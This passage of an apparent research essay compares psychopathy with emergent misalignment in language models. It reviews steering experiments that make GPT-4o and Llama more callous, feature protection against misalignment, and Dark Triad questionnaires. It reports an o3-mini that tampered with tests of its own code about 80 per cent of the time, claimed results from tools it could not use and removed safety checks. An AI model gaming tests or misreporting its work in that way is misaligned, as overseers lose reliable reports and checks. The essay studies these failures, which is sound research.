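Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature works similarly. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. Strong steering makes a model incoherent, so the researchers increased the strength only as long as no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

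In the same study, Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in a fixed set of 6,000, which is a closer parallel to a small copying error. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, even though the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

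So the internal change began well before the visible one. One possible reason is that when a language model turns internal scores into probabilities, adding to a score multiplies the odds. If each equal increase in the feature multiplied the odds of a malicious answer by ten, starting from 1 to 1,000, the probability would rise from 0.1 per cent to 1, 9, 50 and then 91 per cent. A test with 44 prompts, like the one Wang and colleagues used, might well show no malicious answers at the first two levels and then a sudden change at the third.

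Protecting features from change can have an equally uneven effect. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning from altering chosen features. Misalignment dropped sharply when the number of protected features rose from 10 to 13. Protecting only the three extra features did little, so the drop depended on how many features were protected, not on those three in particular. Misalignment came back with prolonged training.

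Berg and Lulla (2026) ran the experiment closest to psychopathy, reported in *Exploitation Without Deception*. They studied the Dark Triad, psychologists' collective name for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model answer 140 questionnaire items once as a ruthless person and once as a kind one, and found the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. Then they strengthened the top three and gave the model several tests. The table shows its average scores, all on scales from 1 to 5.

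| Strength of steering | Callousness | Enjoyment of others' suffering | Caring about others | Reading emotions | Ruthless choices in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 3.92 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 1.47 | 4.57 | 3.67 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.15 |

All the changes were gradual. The model became more callous but lost little of its ability to recognise feelings, much as people high in these traits are thought to. This is the best evidence from language models that concern weakens gradually, although it comes from one model and only three levels of steering.

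The gradual range was also narrow. When Berg and Lulla strengthened five features at 0.4, the model gave usable answers to only 3 of the 12 scenarios. Weakening the features at −0.4 raised callousness slightly, to 2.10, rather than lowering it. The model also endorsed harm in 40 per cent of the dilemmas where harm would achieve little, up from 20 per cent.

In Berg and Lulla's own figures, the three features together raised the ruthlessness score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). This does not support their claim that the features reinforce one another by raising the score more in combination than they do separately. Some individual choices behaved differently from the average. The model became willing to profit from another person's misunderstanding only when all three features were active, so a particular choice could have a threshold while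 the average rose smoothly.

### One kind of callousness or several

If callousness in a model were a single quantity, one measurement would show how far the model had gone wrong. There is some evidence that it is. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* attributes different types of harmful response to one shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues also describe a study by Soligo and colleagues that found a single direction linked to misalignment. Adding it to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models improved them all.

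But Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misconduct, and Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Misconduct in these models, like psychopathy as measured by the PCL-R, can have an overall tendency and also components that vary separately.

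Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the case of a flawed reward function than fine-tuning on bad examples is. They examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained on programming tasks with an automatic grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests of its own code. By the end of training the model was cheating about 80 per cent of the time, while a comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. The cheating model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. The gap in the reward had produced a few specific faults that a general test missed.

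Berg and Lulla report a split in the other direction, since steering left deception unchanged. One of their tests, a game where the model could mislead another player, was probably not sensitive enough, because the model made the same choices even when they instructed it to be a manipulative person. Two scenarios about lying are more convincing. Steering left both at the lowest score, but under the manipulative instruction the average over all 12 scenarios was 4.83 out of 5, which is possible only if both rose to at least 3. The scenarios could therefore detect dishonesty, and steering produced none. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more thoroughly than kindness, though two scenarios are limited evidence for that.

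Even a single kind of misconduct may depend on the situation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned on a broad range of questions, but much more on some than on others. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be most affected.

Attempts to improve a model's character also have uneven results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often insufficient, whereas in emergent misalignment a narrow set of bad examples has broad effects. The content of the training may explain some of the difference, because stories about admirable AIs and documents describing Claude's principles improved its conduct in situations quite unlike those in the texts. Such texts describe a whole character,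 which a set of correct answers may not. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, gives the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason for such research.

If a brain-like AGI had a weak social drive, the weakness would presumably show wherever that drive mattered. But a language model can be considerate in one setting and ruthless in another, so its average behaviour across settings could fail to describe how it acts in either.

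### Psychopathy questionnaires for models

Several researchers have given language models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), most models scored at or below the human norm for psychopathy. One version of GPT-3.5 scored very high on both psychopathy and narcissism, and zero on a scale of attempts to make a good impression. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that models usually scored lower on psychopathy than on the other two traits, but that many gave inconsistent answers to statements about the same trait. All of these models are now obsolete, but results like these are still difficult to interpret.

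A low score may mean only that the model has learned which answers sound good. People do the same, and psychologists study it by asking them to fake their answers. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to seven models, telling them to look as good or as bad as possible while answering as if they were applying for a job or undergoing a forensic evaluation. Berg and Lulla raised Llama's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 4.66 out of 5 by telling it to be a manipulative person, without altering the model itself.

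A model's self-description can also change without its choices changing. Besides the features they found by comparing ruthless and kind answers, Berg and Lulla tried three whose labels matched words such as "narcissistic". Strengthening these raised the model's score on the Dark Triad questionnaire to 2.96, but its choices in the 12 scenarios were no more ruthless than before. The scenarios are also a questionnaire, in which the model gives a number for what it would do, so neither measure can replace watching a model act, as Wang and colleagues did with the one that cheated.

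Questionnaires are more useful for following one model under fixed instructions, where a change in its answers at least shows that something has changed. They cannot show whether callous models form a distinct class, because taxometric tests need hundreds of separate individuals and repeated runs of one model do not provide them. In Berg and Lulla's study, steering increased ruthless choices by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, which they report as 10.6 standard deviations. A difference of 10.6 standard deviations between two groups of people would be extraordinary. Here, though, the standard deviation is less than a tenth of a point, because it measures only how much the same model's average varied over five runs, rather than how much individuals differ.
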